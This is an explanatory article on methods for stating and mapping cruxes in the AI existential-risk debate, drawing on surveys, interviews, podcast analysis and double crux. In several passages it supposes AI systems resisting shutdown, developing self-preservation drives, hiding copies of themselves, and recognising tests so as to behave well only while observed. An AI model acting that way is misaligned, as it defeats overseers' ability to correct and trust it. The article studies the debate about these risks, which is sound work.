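# Methods for stating and mapping cruxes in the AI risk debate

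## What a crux is and why people look for them

Much of the debate about AI risk concerns the probability that advanced artificial intelligence will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster, with 2100 as the usual cutoff. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance at 99%, while the AI researcher Yann LeCun considers it effectively zero. The disagreement extends beyond a few outliers. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares these figures with the answers of the audience at a Harvard event, whose median beforehand was between 40% and 60%.

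A crux is a belief that a person's view depends on, so the view would change if the person learned they were wrong about the belief. People look for cruxes because it is hard to argue directly about a single overall probability. A disagreement about something that probability depends on may be open to evidence, or at least easier to discuss.

### Why comparing overall probabilities is not enough

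Two people who quote a figure for AI risk may have different events in mind. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found writers on both sides of the debate using "existential", "catastrophic" and "extreme" risk as if they were synonyms. The choice of event can change the figure a good deal. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, cited in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, the median AI expert gave a 12% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 but only 3% for AI-caused extinction. For superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accuracy on short-range questions, the figures were 2.13% and 0.38%. Definitions don't explain the whole disagreement, though, since the experts' figures were several times higher than the superforecasters' for both events.

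People can interpret the same wording differently. In the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, from February 2026, 59 people estimated the chance of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment" before 2100, and their answers ranged from 5% to 95%. One respondent put extinction itself below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which they said might not make the future bad. Another did not count a future as disempowerment if people's considered preferences still had a major influence on it.

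A single probability also mixes evidence with ignorance. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, proposes splitting an expert's view into three parts that add up to one: certainty that the catastrophe will happen, certainty that it will not, and ignorance. The probability is then the certainty in favour divided by the sum of the two certainties. Someone with 0.0005 in favour, 0.4995 against and 0.5 ignorance has a probability of 0.1%. Someone with 0.0005 in favour, 0.0015 against and 0.998 ignorance has a probability of 25%. The second probability is 250 times the first, though both people give the case for catastrophe the same weight, because they differ on the case against and on how much they admit to not knowing. The example is hypothetical, and Lohn thinks that real sceptics and worriers probably do weigh the case for catastrophe differently.

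People can disagree about an overall probability while agreeing on most of the judgements behind it. Rosenberg and colleagues ran a two-month trial with 22 forecasters and experts, whose two camps finished with median overall probabilities of 0.12% and 20%. Yet both camps thought AI would probably surpass humans in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains by 2100, with medians of 90% in the sceptical camp and 88% in the concerned camp. Members of the two camps could therefore argue at length about whether powerful AI will arrive this century without discussing anything they disagreed about.

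### Two senses of the word

In ordinary argument, a crux is all-or-nothing, in that giving up the belief reverses the conclusion. Suppose someone wants governments to license the training of the largest AI models because she thinks developers cannot tell beforehand whether a model will be dangerous. She would drop the proposal if she came to think they could, so her belief about testing is a crux for her. She may also sincerely dislike large technology companies and mention it whenever the subject comes up. But if she would favour licensing even without that dislike, it is not a crux, and an opponent who talks her out of it will not change her mind about licensing.

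A conclusion can lack a crux in this sense. If she has three reasons for licensing and any two would be enough, giving up one of them would not reverse her view.

In the graded sense, a crux is a belief whose truth or falsity would shift someone's estimate by an amount worth caring about. This sense suits probabilities, which change by degrees. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) used it in *Conditional Trees*, where they asked 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three highly skilled forecasters for plausible events that would significantly shift their estimate of the probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100. The drawback is that almost anything relevant is a crux to some tiny extent, so separating the important beliefs from the rest requires numbers.

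### Conditional probability and the branch rule

The numbers come from conditional probability, the probability of one event on the supposition that another has happened. Let U stand for the ultimate question, the large claim in dispute (here, that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100), and let C stand for a possible crux. P(U | C) means the probability of U given C. The following rule, which textbooks call the law of total probability, joins the branch where C is true to the branch where it is false:

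P(U) = P(C) × P(U | C) + P(not C) × P(U | not C)

Suppose C is the claim that by 2030 some AI system will be able to copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown. Ana gives C a 30% chance. She puts the risk of catastrophe at 40% if C is true and 5% if it is false. Her overall estimate of the risk is 0.30 × 0.40 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.12 + 0.035 = 0.155, or 15.5%.

The result is a weighted average, so it always lies between the two conditional figures, which gives a quick check on any proposed crux. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey of a standing panel, the median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 (the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years) at 2% if AI progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Someone who accepted both figures, and thought no other pace possible, could move anywhere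 between 2% and 10% by changing their mind about speed, but could not reach 0.1% or 50%. Disagreement about the pace of progress to 2030 might therefore explain a fivefold gap between two people, but it could not explain a hundredfold gap on its own.

Now give Ana three friends who all have the same overall estimate, about 6%.

| | Chance of C | Risk if C is true | Risk if C is false | Overall risk |
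|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 30% | 40% | 5% | 15.5% |
| Ben | 3% | 40% | 5% | 6.05% |
| Carla | 30% | 8.5% | 5% | 6.05% |
| Dan | 10% | 20% | 4.5% | 6.05% |

Ana needs a different conversation with each of the other three, though she would appear to have the same disagreement with all of them if the four only traded overall probabilities. She should talk with Ben about C: what current systems can do, how fast they are improving, and what tests would reveal the ability. They may not need to persuade each other, because by 2030 they will know whether C came true, and either way they will then agree exactly.

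A conversation with Carla about C is useless, since they already agree on it. They disagree about what would follow if C came true, perhaps about whether people would notice such a system and contain it. Waiting to see whether C comes true could also widen the gap between their estimates, which would grow from about 9 percentage points to more than 31 if it does.

Dan and Ana differ on both the chance of C and the conditional risks, and there is no unique way to divide the gap between the two. If Ana adopted only Dan's chance of C, her estimate would fall to 8.5%, closing 7 points of the gap. If she adopted only his conditional risks, it would fall to 9.15%, closing 6.35 points. Together these exceed the full gap of 9.45 points because the chance of C and the conditional risks are multiplied together.

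Carla's pattern turns up in real forecasts. Rosenberg and colleagues asked both camps how likely it was that, by 2030, there would be a theoretical solution to the alignment problem (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) that most people who had thought carefully about it would accept. The median estimate in both camps was 5%, but they disagreed about whether such a solution would matter. The median concerned participant thought it would cut the risk from 25% to 2%, while the median sceptic thought it would leave the risk unchanged.

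A conditional probability depends on what C would reveal about the world as well as what C would cause. For example, a forecaster may think strict AI rules would help, yet give a higher risk of catastrophe if the US government passes them, because she expects legislators to do so only if AI has become alarming. Rosenberg and colleagues believe most of their participants took into account everything C would reveal. Two people who give the same probability agree less than they think if one considered only C's effects and the other also considered what C would reveal.

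The branch rule also connects the two senses of "crux". Suppose Ana supports licensing whenever she thinks the risk is above 10%. Learning that C is false would lower her estimate from 15.5% to 5%, so C is a graded crux for her estimate and an all-or-nothing crux for her policy. Some people's policy views don't depend on their estimates in this way. One sceptic in the 22-person trial held that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying calls for the same policy response as a 25% chance. A fact that moved this person between those two estimates would be a large crux for the probability but wouldn't change the policy they support.

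### Red flags and expected updates

Some people use "crux" for any event that would change their mind dramatically, however improbable they think it. Rosenberg and colleagues call such an event a red flag if it would raise the estimate of risk and a green flag if it would lower it. They reserve "crux" for a question whose answer a person expects to move their estimate on average, with each possible answer weighted by its probability.

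The median sceptic's answers in their trial show the difference. This sceptic said that two separate events by 2030 in which AIs killed large and increasing numbers of people would raise the risk thirteenfold, from 0.1% to 1.3%, but gave those events only about a 0.25% chance. If these medians are treated as one person's views, the branch rule implies that the estimate would fall by about 0.003 of a percentage point in the 99.75% of cases where the killings do not happen. This sceptic will therefore very probably learn almost nothing from the question by 2030.

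Rosenberg and colleagues give an example of a strong question for a concerned participant whose estimate starts at 25%. She thinks there is a 20% chance of an event that would lower her estimate to 6.2%. If the event doesn't happen, her estimate rises to 29.7%. Either answer changes her estimate, by about 7.5 percentage points on average, though the proportional change is much smaller than the sceptic's thirteenfold jump. Value of information, a measure of how far someone expects an answer to change their estimate, is high for questions like hers and low for most red flags.

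Sceptics' red flags have to be unlikely as a matter of arithmetic. Someone who now puts the risk at 1%, but thinks they might later put it at 10%, must already include that possibility in today's estimate. A 20% chance of ending up at 10% would alone contribute 2 percentage points, more than the whole estimate. The writer Joe Carlsmith therefore states that a person at 1% should think it less than 10% likely that they will ever be at 10%. Anyone who dismisses the risk is in effect claiming to be very confident that they will never become worried, and Carlsmith asks whether they really are that confident.

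Red flags are useful for monitoring, where opponents can agree in advance on what would count as one and it doesn't matter much that it probably won't occur. Questions with a fair chance of coming out either way are more useful for deciding what to investigate next. McCaslin and colleagues therefore asked interviewees for events they thought were at least 10% likely, though in some cases that probability assumed an earlier event had happened.

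### From objections to changed estimates

Work on a real dispute starts with gathering objections, because people are poor at guessing why their opponents disagree. The next step is to find which objections the conclusion depends on. Two people can do this through double crux, a conversation in which they search for a belief that is a crux for both of them. Alternatively, an analyst can break the case for catastrophe into a chain of premises. Once there are more than a few claims, it helps to draw them, with links showing which claims support or count against others. Adding probabilities to the links turns the drawing into a network of connected branch rules. Some of the uncertain claims can then become forecasting questions, each with a date and rules for deciding the answer, and researchers can score the questions by how much the answers would change people's views. The last step is to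 check whether anyone's views did change.

Three tests apply to every method. The first is whether the method locates the disagreement, for example by showing that two people agree on C but differ on the risk given C. A list of forty objections fails this test if nobody knows which of them matter.

A method should also produce something that other people can check. People can check a forecast once the question resolves. Readers can check whether an argument map matches what the people in the dispute wrote, but the map doesn't show whether the claims are true. Anyone can check whether a person's conditional probabilities obey the branch rule, but if C never happens, no later event will show whether the estimate of the risk given C was right.

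The last question is whether the method changes people's estimates. Answering it requires estimates from before and after the exercise and an explanation for any change, since people also change their estimates because of the news or because their friends have changed theirs. The evidence so far supports modest hopes. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, a careers organisation's summary of the 2022 tournament and related work, reports little convergence between the camps after extensive debate. An exercise can be useful even if estimates barely converge. Ana and Carla could finish theirs with the same 15.5% and 6.05% they started with, and still know that they should stop arguing about whether C will happen.

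## Collecting objections through interviews, surveys and transcripts

An analyst who wants to know why people accept or reject the case for AI catastrophe can interview them, survey them, or study what they have said in public. Reading the published literature is not enough. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), which draws on interviews with 17 AI safety experts, points out that many ideas in the field exist only in people's heads and in lunchtime conversations. Sceptics have published even less. Swoboda and colleagues found plenty of criticism of the existential-risk case in the media but hardly any academic papers that set it out systematically.

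### Choices that shape the list

A random sample from a defined group, such as authors at a conference, lets the analyst estimate how common an objection is in that group. Recruiting only sceptics produces more objections per interview but doesn't show how common they are. In both cases, the people who agree to take part may differ from those who don't. For example, an invitation that mentions AI risk will attract people who already have strong opinions about it.

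Open questions can bring up objections the analyst hadn't thought of, but silence is hard to interpret. If 17 of 97 people say that misuse of AI worries them more than AI with the wrong goals, the other 80 may agree but not have mentioned it. Asking everyone to respond to the same fixed statements avoids this problem and also lets the analyst see which beliefs go together. But respondents can't choose an objection that isn't on the list, so it makes sense to start with open interviews and use them to write the survey.

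The arguments interviewers present also influence the answers. For example, someone who has just heard that an AI might resist shutdown will probably talk about off switches.

The analyst then has to code the answers, or sort them under labels. The broader the labels, the more common each objection looks. "Engineers will test for that" and "companies lose money on unsafe products" could both go under "developers will solve the problem anyway", which might then top the list. They could also be counted as two separate, less common objections. Having two people code the same answers separately will expose vague labels, but it won't settle how broad a label should be.

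### Interviews with researchers and sceptics

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers. According to *Interviews*, the project's summary page, Gates selected 92 of them at random from submissions to two large machine-learning conferences and found the other five through recommendations. Gates recruited by cold email, according to *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*. The invitation didn't mention AI safety, which should have reduced self-selection by opinion, but few people replied. In conversations of 40 to 60 minutes, Gates asked what the researchers thought of two arguments: that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, which is dangerous, and that such systems will have an incentive to stop people from shutting them off.

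Three quarters of the researchers said at some point that humanity would eventually build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Gates described as AI that could perhaps replace people in all current jobs. Among the 22% who thought it would never happen, the most common reason was that they couldn't see current progress leading to it. The interviews took place before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so they are a poor guide to how many researchers would say this now.

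Participants were split on both arguments. People who rejected the first argument often said that developers would solve the problem in the normal course of their work, or that testing would catch failures before release. Others said that humans have alignment problems too, that nobody would design the objective in a dangerous way, or that alignment doesn't need to be perfect. The most common replies to the second argument were that developers wouldn't give an AI an objective that led it to resist shutdown, and that humans or other AIs would be watching it.

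Participants who accepted either argument were quite likely to expect AGI, but expecting AGI was less predictive of accepting the arguments. Convincing a sceptic that AGI is coming may therefore not be enough to make them worry about it.

The coding was fairly rough. One person who had not conducted the interviews did most of it, and nobody checked all the labels. The label for "developers will solve it anyway" covered a wide mix of answers. Gates also skipped some questions when a participant seemed uninterested. The list is therefore good evidence that researchers hold these objections, but weak evidence about which are most common.

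When Gates followed up five to six months later, 51% of participants reported a lasting effect on their beliefs and 15% said the interview had led them to do something new at work. During the interviews, 24 of the 58 people Gates asked (41%) said they had changed their mind about something. That share is probably too high for the whole group, since Gates tended not to ask people who seemed unlikely to have changed their minds. None of these figures measures how much anyone's estimate of the risk changed, and there was no comparison group. Gates also looked for features that would predict whether a conversation had lasting effects, but described the process in *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* as messy and did not publish the working.

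Only 41% of Gates's participants had heard of AI alignment, so many were probably giving a first reaction. Lukas Trötzmüller looked for sceptics with more exposure to the arguments. For *Why EAs are skeptical about AI Safety* (2022), he interviewed 22 members of the effective altruism movement, which tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. He advertised in the movement's online groups for people who thought concerns about AI were overblown. He accepted only those who thought AGI could not plausibly cause extinction (leaving aside deliberate misuse) or who thought the movement overrated AI safety. About 90% of them had spent at least ten hours on the subject.

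Some of their objections were not on Gates's list. One interviewee argued that the world is too chaotic for even a superintelligence to control, and compared the problem to forecasting the weather. Another said that humans get their power from cooperation among millions of people rather than from individual intelligence, so a single AI could not defeat them. Others thought that the need for chips, electricity and money would slow any AI that tried to expand.

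The catalogue also contains objections that contradict each other. Some interviewees thought alignment was easy, while others thought it was impossible. An advocate who answered every objection would therefore spend much of the time rebutting claims that a given sceptic also rejects. Trötzmüller did not try to count how often each objection came up, and warned that all the points under a heading might come from one person.

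Many of the objections have nothing to do with the probability of catastrophe. One interviewee thought the people already working on AI safety were so good that the field needed no more resources. Another was suspicious of researchers who call their own field the most important one. Someone who accepts such an objection could put the risk at 10% and still want the movement to spend its money on something else, so the objection would be a crux for spending but not for the size of the risk. Trötzmüller (2023) later combined his interviews with Gates's in an interactive guide, *AI Safety Arguments*.

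In 2019, the research group AI Impacts interviewed a very different set of people for a project on reasons to expect advanced AI to be safe by default (*Interviews on plausibility of AI safety by default*). *Takeaways from safety by default interviews* (Bergal, 2020) lists the interviewees as Ernest Davis, Paul Christiano, Rohin Shah, Adam Gleave and Robin Hanson, all prominent researchers who were relatively optimistic. All five seemed to expect AI to improve without sudden jumps. Shah, Gleave and Christiano also thought people would probably fix problems as they appeared. Christiano added that researchers often solve seemingly hopeless problems within ten years.

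These interviews come closer to identifying cruxes, because some of the researchers said what would change their minds. Shah would be much more worried if AI could jump suddenly from about twice as capable as a human to 10,000 times as capable. He also said that historical studies of how people handled new technologies might change his view of whether AI developers would deal with problems as they arose. Bergal thought this was an important disagreement with the much more pessimistic researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. She had the impression that they expected fast, possibly discontinuous progress, and expected developers to patch over failures and carry on. She also noted that many of the optimists' reasons were not very technical, so economists or sociologists might be better placed to judge them.

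The label "optimist" can mislead. *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism* reports Shah's estimate of a 90% chance that AI will be safe without additional intervention. The remaining 10% chance that it won't be is double the median risk in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, although the two questions differed. Shah and many of Trötzmüller's interviewees could agree that people will fix problems as they come up and still disagree about whether the remaining risk deserves attention.

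### Turning interviews into a survey

Severin Field based the survey for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* on Gates's interviews. Field had the language model Claude extract the main objections from 42 of the interviews, then turned the top nine into statements for people to rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field emailed the survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had written papers for NeurIPS, one of the two conferences Gates had used. About 10% responded, giving a sample of 111.

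Field found that the answers formed two groups. Respondents who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can switch them off, and that warnings of catastrophe are exaggerated. Others saw advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself, and thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. The groups are sets of correlated answers, not separate populations, and it is unclear whether they reflect deeper worldviews.

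The average ratings by profession help to show where the disagreement lies.

| Statement | All respondents who agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
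| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

In one survey, safety researchers and academics gave similar answers on whether advanced AIs will develop self-preservation drives, but very different answers on whether people could always turn them off. If that is right, the two groups would do better to discuss shutdown than self-preservation. The evidence is weak, though, because the survey included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship in Cambridge.

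Fixed statements can also hide ambiguity. In the same survey, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth of respondents agreed with both. These views can be consistent, since someone may think the risk is 2%, that activists exaggerate it, and that 2% is still worth working on. So we can't infer what probability a person has in mind from their agreement that the risks are overstated.

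Many respondents didn't know basic ideas from AI safety. For example, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. This is the idea that AIs with very different final goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. The figure was 58% for scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors) and 33% for the alignment problem. The share who knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well was 21%, which the paper's abstract wrongly gives as the share who had "heard of" it.

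Field suggests that some scepticism comes more from unfamiliarity with these ideas than from disagreement with them. People who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to think catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which means familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in the answers. The causation could also run the other way, because people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it.

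In a small experiment within the survey, Field gave each respondent one of four short passages, three of them warnings about advanced technology and the fourth an ordinary news article about AI, and then repeated the statements. The answers moved slightly towards concern, but not enough to establish that the passages had any effect. This doesn't refute Field's explanation, because reading a few pages is different from knowing a literature. But it suggests that reading a summary of the missing arguments probably won't change a sceptic's mind.

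### Turning a slogan into premises

People often state objections too briefly for anyone to test them. One example is the idea that we can just turn a dangerous AI off, which appears in Trötzmüller's interviews, in Field's survey and in the press. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, asked whether humans wouldn't notice an AI trying to wipe them out and shut down the computers. Swoboda and colleagues combined this with similar remarks to make an explicit argument, which runs roughly as follows:

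1. A superintelligent AI (one far better than humans at almost everything) could threaten humanity only after passing several checkpoints.
2. The checkpoints include people's decisions to build it, to give up control of the resources it needs, to automate the whole economy and to give it access to weapons of mass destruction. Another is their ability to shut it down.
3. People have an opportunity to intervene at every checkpoint.

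The conclusion is that humans can prevent the catastrophe by making the right decisions.

Writing the argument out makes it easier to see what it depends on. Swoboda and colleagues think the checkpoints after a superintelligence is created are weak, because it could hack into weapons systems, make money on financial markets and hide copies of itself. They find the earlier checkpoint, deciding not to build it, more promising, but that would require people to recognise the danger in advance and cooperate, and no leading AI company joined the six-month pause that an open letter called for in 2023.

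The argument also doesn't show that people who have an opportunity will use it. Someone could accept all three premises and still put the risk at 20%, because they expect people to make bad decisions. A sceptic defending a figure of 1% needs a further premise about how likely people are to act in time.

The reply to the argument also has a weak point. Swoboda and colleagues define a superintelligence as better than humans at nearly everything, including planning and persuasion, and infer that it could probably get around human controls. The interviewee who compared the world to the weather denies that intelligence brings this much power. The two sides could argue about off switches for hours when they actually disagree about how much an extremely intelligent system could do.

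Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct two other arguments. According to the distraction argument, talk about existential risk draws attention away from the harm AI does today. They find little evidence for this, and even if it were true, it would have no bearing on how likely a catastrophe is. According to the argument from human frailty, AI is dangerous only in combination with human failings, so reducing those failings would be enough. They reply that if "failings" covers every bad decision, the premise is trivially true of any technology and gives no guidance on how to act.

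This kind of reconstruction can attribute premises to people who don't hold them. Swoboda and colleagues say they are less concerned with interpreting their sources accurately than with presenting a clear argument, and they don't attribute the full set of premises to anyone. A critic could therefore reject their version and keep the objection. An analyst looking for cruxes should show the premises to people who use the slogan and ask which ones they accept.

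### Extracting arguments from podcasts

Prominent people may not have time for a researcher's interview, but many of them will talk to a podcaster for three hours. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to analyse the Lex Fridman Podcast, a long-form interview show whose guests include many AI researchers and executives. They first posted the paper in December 2025 and revised it in September 2026. The revised version covers episodes from April 2018 to March 2026 and works as follows:

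1. Two language models, DeepSeek and Claude, separately summarise what each guest said about the effects of AI. A third model, GPT-4.1, combines the summaries.
2. The first two models list each guest's conclusions and the premises behind them, including unstated premises that the argument needs. They label each premise as a fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value judgement. GPT-4.1 compares the two lists and settles on a final version, as it does in the later steps.
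3. The models sort the conclusions by topic and mark them as optimistic, neutral or pessimistic.
4. They pair each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one on the same topic, leaving out pairs from the same speaker. They keep a pair only if nobody could consistently hold both conclusions.
5. In each remaining pair they look for premises that contradict each other, which the paper calls divergences.
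6. They mark a divergence as a root if it would remain after the speakers had resolved the others.

The models identified 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk, which gave 9,182 pairs. They classified 82% of these pairs as real disagreements and identified 12,761 root divergences in them. Causal claims made up 40.1% of the roots but only 28.6% of the premises, and forecasts made up 25.7% of the roots but only 10.7% of the premises. Facts made up just 19.0% of the roots, compared with 38.6% of the premises. Value judgements were also underrepresented among the roots, though less so (11.1% against 16.6%). On this evidence, the guests mostly disagree about what AI will do and why, and much less about what it can do now or whether extinction would be bad.

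The comparison between Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy shows what the output looks like. LeCun concluded that catastrophic risks are overstated and that gradual development and countermeasures can manage them. Yampolskiy concluded that it is impossible to guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence. The models found three root divergences:

- whether capabilities will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up
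- whether good AIs could stop rogue ones and make failures recoverable
- whether the historical pattern of countermeasures applies to risks that allow no second chance

This is much more useful than knowing that LeCun puts the risk near zero and Yampolskiy at 99%. But the last two roots set different claims by LeCun against the same premise from Yampolskiy, that an existential failure allows no second chance, so they may be closer to one disagreement than two. It is also doubtful whether the two conclusions conflict, since someone could think that permanent safety is impossible to guarantee and that the risk is still small enough to manage, as most people think about flying.

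Koçak and colleagues checked the extraction step by asking two doctoral students to extract arguments from 30 summaries themselves and then review the models' work. In November 2025, one or both students had reservations about 11 of 109 extracted arguments. After the team improved the system, both accepted 196 of 200 without reservation, and neither found anything invented. The second check used the same 30 summaries as the first, though. The students also compared the arguments with the summaries rather than the original transcripts, so they could have missed anything the models distorted or left out when summarising.

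The later steps have less support, and the students did not review them. For existential risk, DeepSeek and Claude both found the conflict in 74.2% of cases and agreed on its exact location in 59.9%. Both matched the final decision on what counted as a root 72.5% of the time. The results also count conclusions rather than people, so a guest who drew many conclusions about AI affects the percentages more than one who drew few.

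### Which objections hold a view in place

Koçak and colleagues caution that the reasoning people express may not be the private reasoning that produced their opinion. A guest may choose arguments that suit the audience, or may have formed the opinion years ago and found the arguments later. A root divergence is therefore only a candidate crux, because losing the point might not change either speaker's mind.

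This would be true even if everyone were completely candid. The models identified three parallel routes to the conclusion in LeCun's argument. One relies on AI assistants that block attempts at manipulation and on breakthroughs spreading rapidly among companies, and doesn't use the premise that superintelligence will arrive gradually. If LeCun came to expect a sudden leap, he could still use this route to support his conclusion, but the transcript doesn't show whether he would.

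The gap between public and private reasoning matters most for the finding about values, since people often leave their values unstated. Koçak and colleagues reply that their method recovers implicit premises, and that the two-month trial by Rosenberg and colleagues also found little moral conflict. The first reply has limited force because the models fill in whatever premise would make the argument coherent, and can't recover a motive the speaker has hidden or isn't aware of. The trial is better evidence because its participants had weeks to question each other, but they too could report only the reasons they were willing to give.

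How much this matters depends on how the results will be used. A legislator who wants to know what the public debate is about can use them as they are, because that debate consists of stated arguments. Someone who hopes to change LeCun's mind, or to predict what would change it, needs evidence about LeCun that no transcript provides.

All these catalogues are good at showing that an objection exists, and anyone designing a survey or drawing an argument map should check it against them for omissions. But they don't show how much anyone's opinion depends on an objection. Half the interviewees may mention an objection that affects none of their opinions, and one person's estimate may be low only because of an objection that nobody else mentions.

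Interviewers can test whether an objection is a crux by asking, "If you became convinced that this objection was wrong, what would your estimate be?" Suppose two sceptics both put the risk at 2% and say that people could switch a dangerous AI off. If one answers 3% and the other 25%, the off switch is a crux only for the second. People may be bad at predicting their own reactions, so the answers need checking where possible. This is partly why some interviewers ask for forecastable events.

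Later events sometimes test an objection. One of Trötzmüller's sceptics said in 2022 that a computer would never come up with a reasonable prediction of its own about when AGI will arrive. Language models now produce such forecasts on request. It would be worth asking that person whether they accept that the claim was wrong, and whether their view of the risk has changed.

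## Double crux: two people search for the belief they both depend on

Asking people what their estimate would be without a given objection can reveal their individual cruxes. In double crux, two people who disagree both answer this question and look for a belief that both their views depend on. The term refers to both the conversation and the shared belief. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning, was teaching the method by late 2015. Sabien (2017), in *Double crux*, explained it to people who hadn't attended a workshop.

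Sabien, in the CFAR handbook's version of *Double Crux*, counts the exercise as a success once both people accept the same if-then statements, even if they still disagree. For example, they might agree that schools should have uniforms if uniforms prevent bullying and shouldn't otherwise. Ana and Ben were in that position, since they disagreed only about the chance of C. Ana and Carla would have to look for a double crux among their reasons for expecting different consequences.

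### The procedure

1. The pair state their disagreement. They may hold opposite views or give different probabilities for the same claim.
2. They make it concrete by defining their terms and choosing a specific case. Sabien recommends talking about actions where possible, because "we should do X before Y" is easier to evaluate than "X is better than Y".
3. Each person lists their own cruxes, asking what would change their own mind.
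4. They compare lists and look for a belief that matters to both of them and that they disagree about.
5. They test the candidate. Each person supposes that the other is right about it and asks whether their view of the original claim would really change.
6. They treat the shared crux as a new disagreement and repeat the process, ideally until they reach something they can look up or test.

The third step differs most from ordinary argument, in which people guess at their opponent's reasons and attack them. Someone who wants to win has an incentive to hide the reason that matters, perhaps in a long list of others. Double crux has each person state that reason, since people know their own beliefs much better than their opponent does. People can also do this step alone, as the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris did in a 2020 talk, *My personal cruxes for working on AI safety*. He warned that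 many of its claims would probably look dumb to him a year later.

Both people must be willing to lose the argument and must assume that the other is sincere. They also need to believe that the question has an answer and to know something about the subject. One reader of the handbook described people who knew no medicine discussing whether a surgeon was operating correctly. They should have consulted a textbook instead of looking for a crux among their existing beliefs.

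A facilitator can keep track of the lists and ask, "Is that a crux for you?" when the conversation drifts. In a three-person version of the exercise, whoever is talking least tries to work out where the other two are misunderstanding each other, then offers a translation. Rosenberg and colleagues used moderators for calls between opponents in their 22-person trial. Software may also be able to do some of this, and developers announced a Double Crux Bot in January 2024. A chatbot can ask both people what they would think if a premise were false, which a model that analyses podcast transcripts cannot do.

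### A worked example

Suppose Mei says that AI is going to get out of control, and Jonas calls this science fiction. "Out of control" could mean anything from rude chatbots to extinction, so they agree to discuss the chance that AI systems permanently take control of the world from humans before 2100. Mei says 20% and Jonas says 2%.

Mei's list includes the belief that AI systems will do most AI research within ten years, leaving people little time to react. She also thinks developers would not notice a system working against them, while Jonas thinks they would catch it before it did serious harm. He adds that governments would intervene after a bad accident, but Mei agrees, so that belief can't explain their disagreement.

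They start with the claim about the speed of AI research because they have argued about it before. Each works out what their estimate would be if the claim were true and if it were false, then does the same for the claim about detection.

| Claim | Mei, if true | Mei, if false | Jonas, if true | Jonas, if false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems will do most AI research within ten years | 26% | 6% | 2.2% | 1.8% |
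| Developers would catch a system working against them in time | 3% | 23% | 1% | 21% |

The first claim is a crux for Mei only. If she persuaded Jonas that AI will soon do most AI research, his estimate would rise by only 0.2 percentage points, so they discard the claim.

The second claim matters to both. Mei puts the chance that developers would catch the system at 15%, and Jonas puts it at 95%. If he adopted her 15%, his estimate would rise from 2% to 18%, closing 16 of the 18 points between them. The remaining 2-point difference, over what would follow in each case, is too small to be worth much debate.

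They then ask why they disagree about detection. Jonas relies on tests before release, while Mei expects capable systems to recognise a test and behave well until it is over. Both say they would change their minds about detection if they turned out to be wrong about whether systems can do this. Their disagreement about the fate of the world has narrowed to whether AI systems can tell tests from real use, which researchers can study by experiment.

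The figures in the table are only predictions, and Sabien acknowledges that a pair may settle their crux and find that one person's view of the original claim hasn't changed. They would still have learned that the person's real reason was something else.

### Beliefs with many supports

In *Contra double crux*, Lewis (2017) objected that most carefully considered beliefs have no crux, because they rest on many considerations that each contribute a little. Two people who disagree are even less likely to share one.

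Suppose someone gives a claim odds of 1 to 4 in favour, a probability of 20%. She then learns of four independent considerations, each of which doubles the odds, so they rise to 16 to 4, or 80%. If she later finds that one of the considerations was worthless, the odds fall to 8 to 4, or 67%. Losing a second would leave her at 50%. She would have to lose three before she thought the claim more likely false than true, so none of the four is a crux in the all-or-nothing sense.

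Now suppose her opponent starts from the same odds but accepts only one of the four considerations, and so is at 33%. If he accepted any one of the other three, he would move to 50%. He would have to accept all three to reach 80%, so the pair need a separate conversation about each.

A crux can also matter more to one person than to the other. Lewis had a bet with Carl Shulman, another researcher, about whether the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was doing good research. Lewis expected to think much better of MIRI's work after losing the bet, but saw no reason why Shulman should think much worse of it if Shulman lost. Shulman's favourable view might depend on other evidence.

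Lewis also proposed a way to check whether a claimed crux is real. If a conclusion can't be true unless the crux is, nobody should be more confident in the conclusion than in the crux. Lewis offered odds of five to one that more than a quarter of the cruxes trained people came up with would break this rule.

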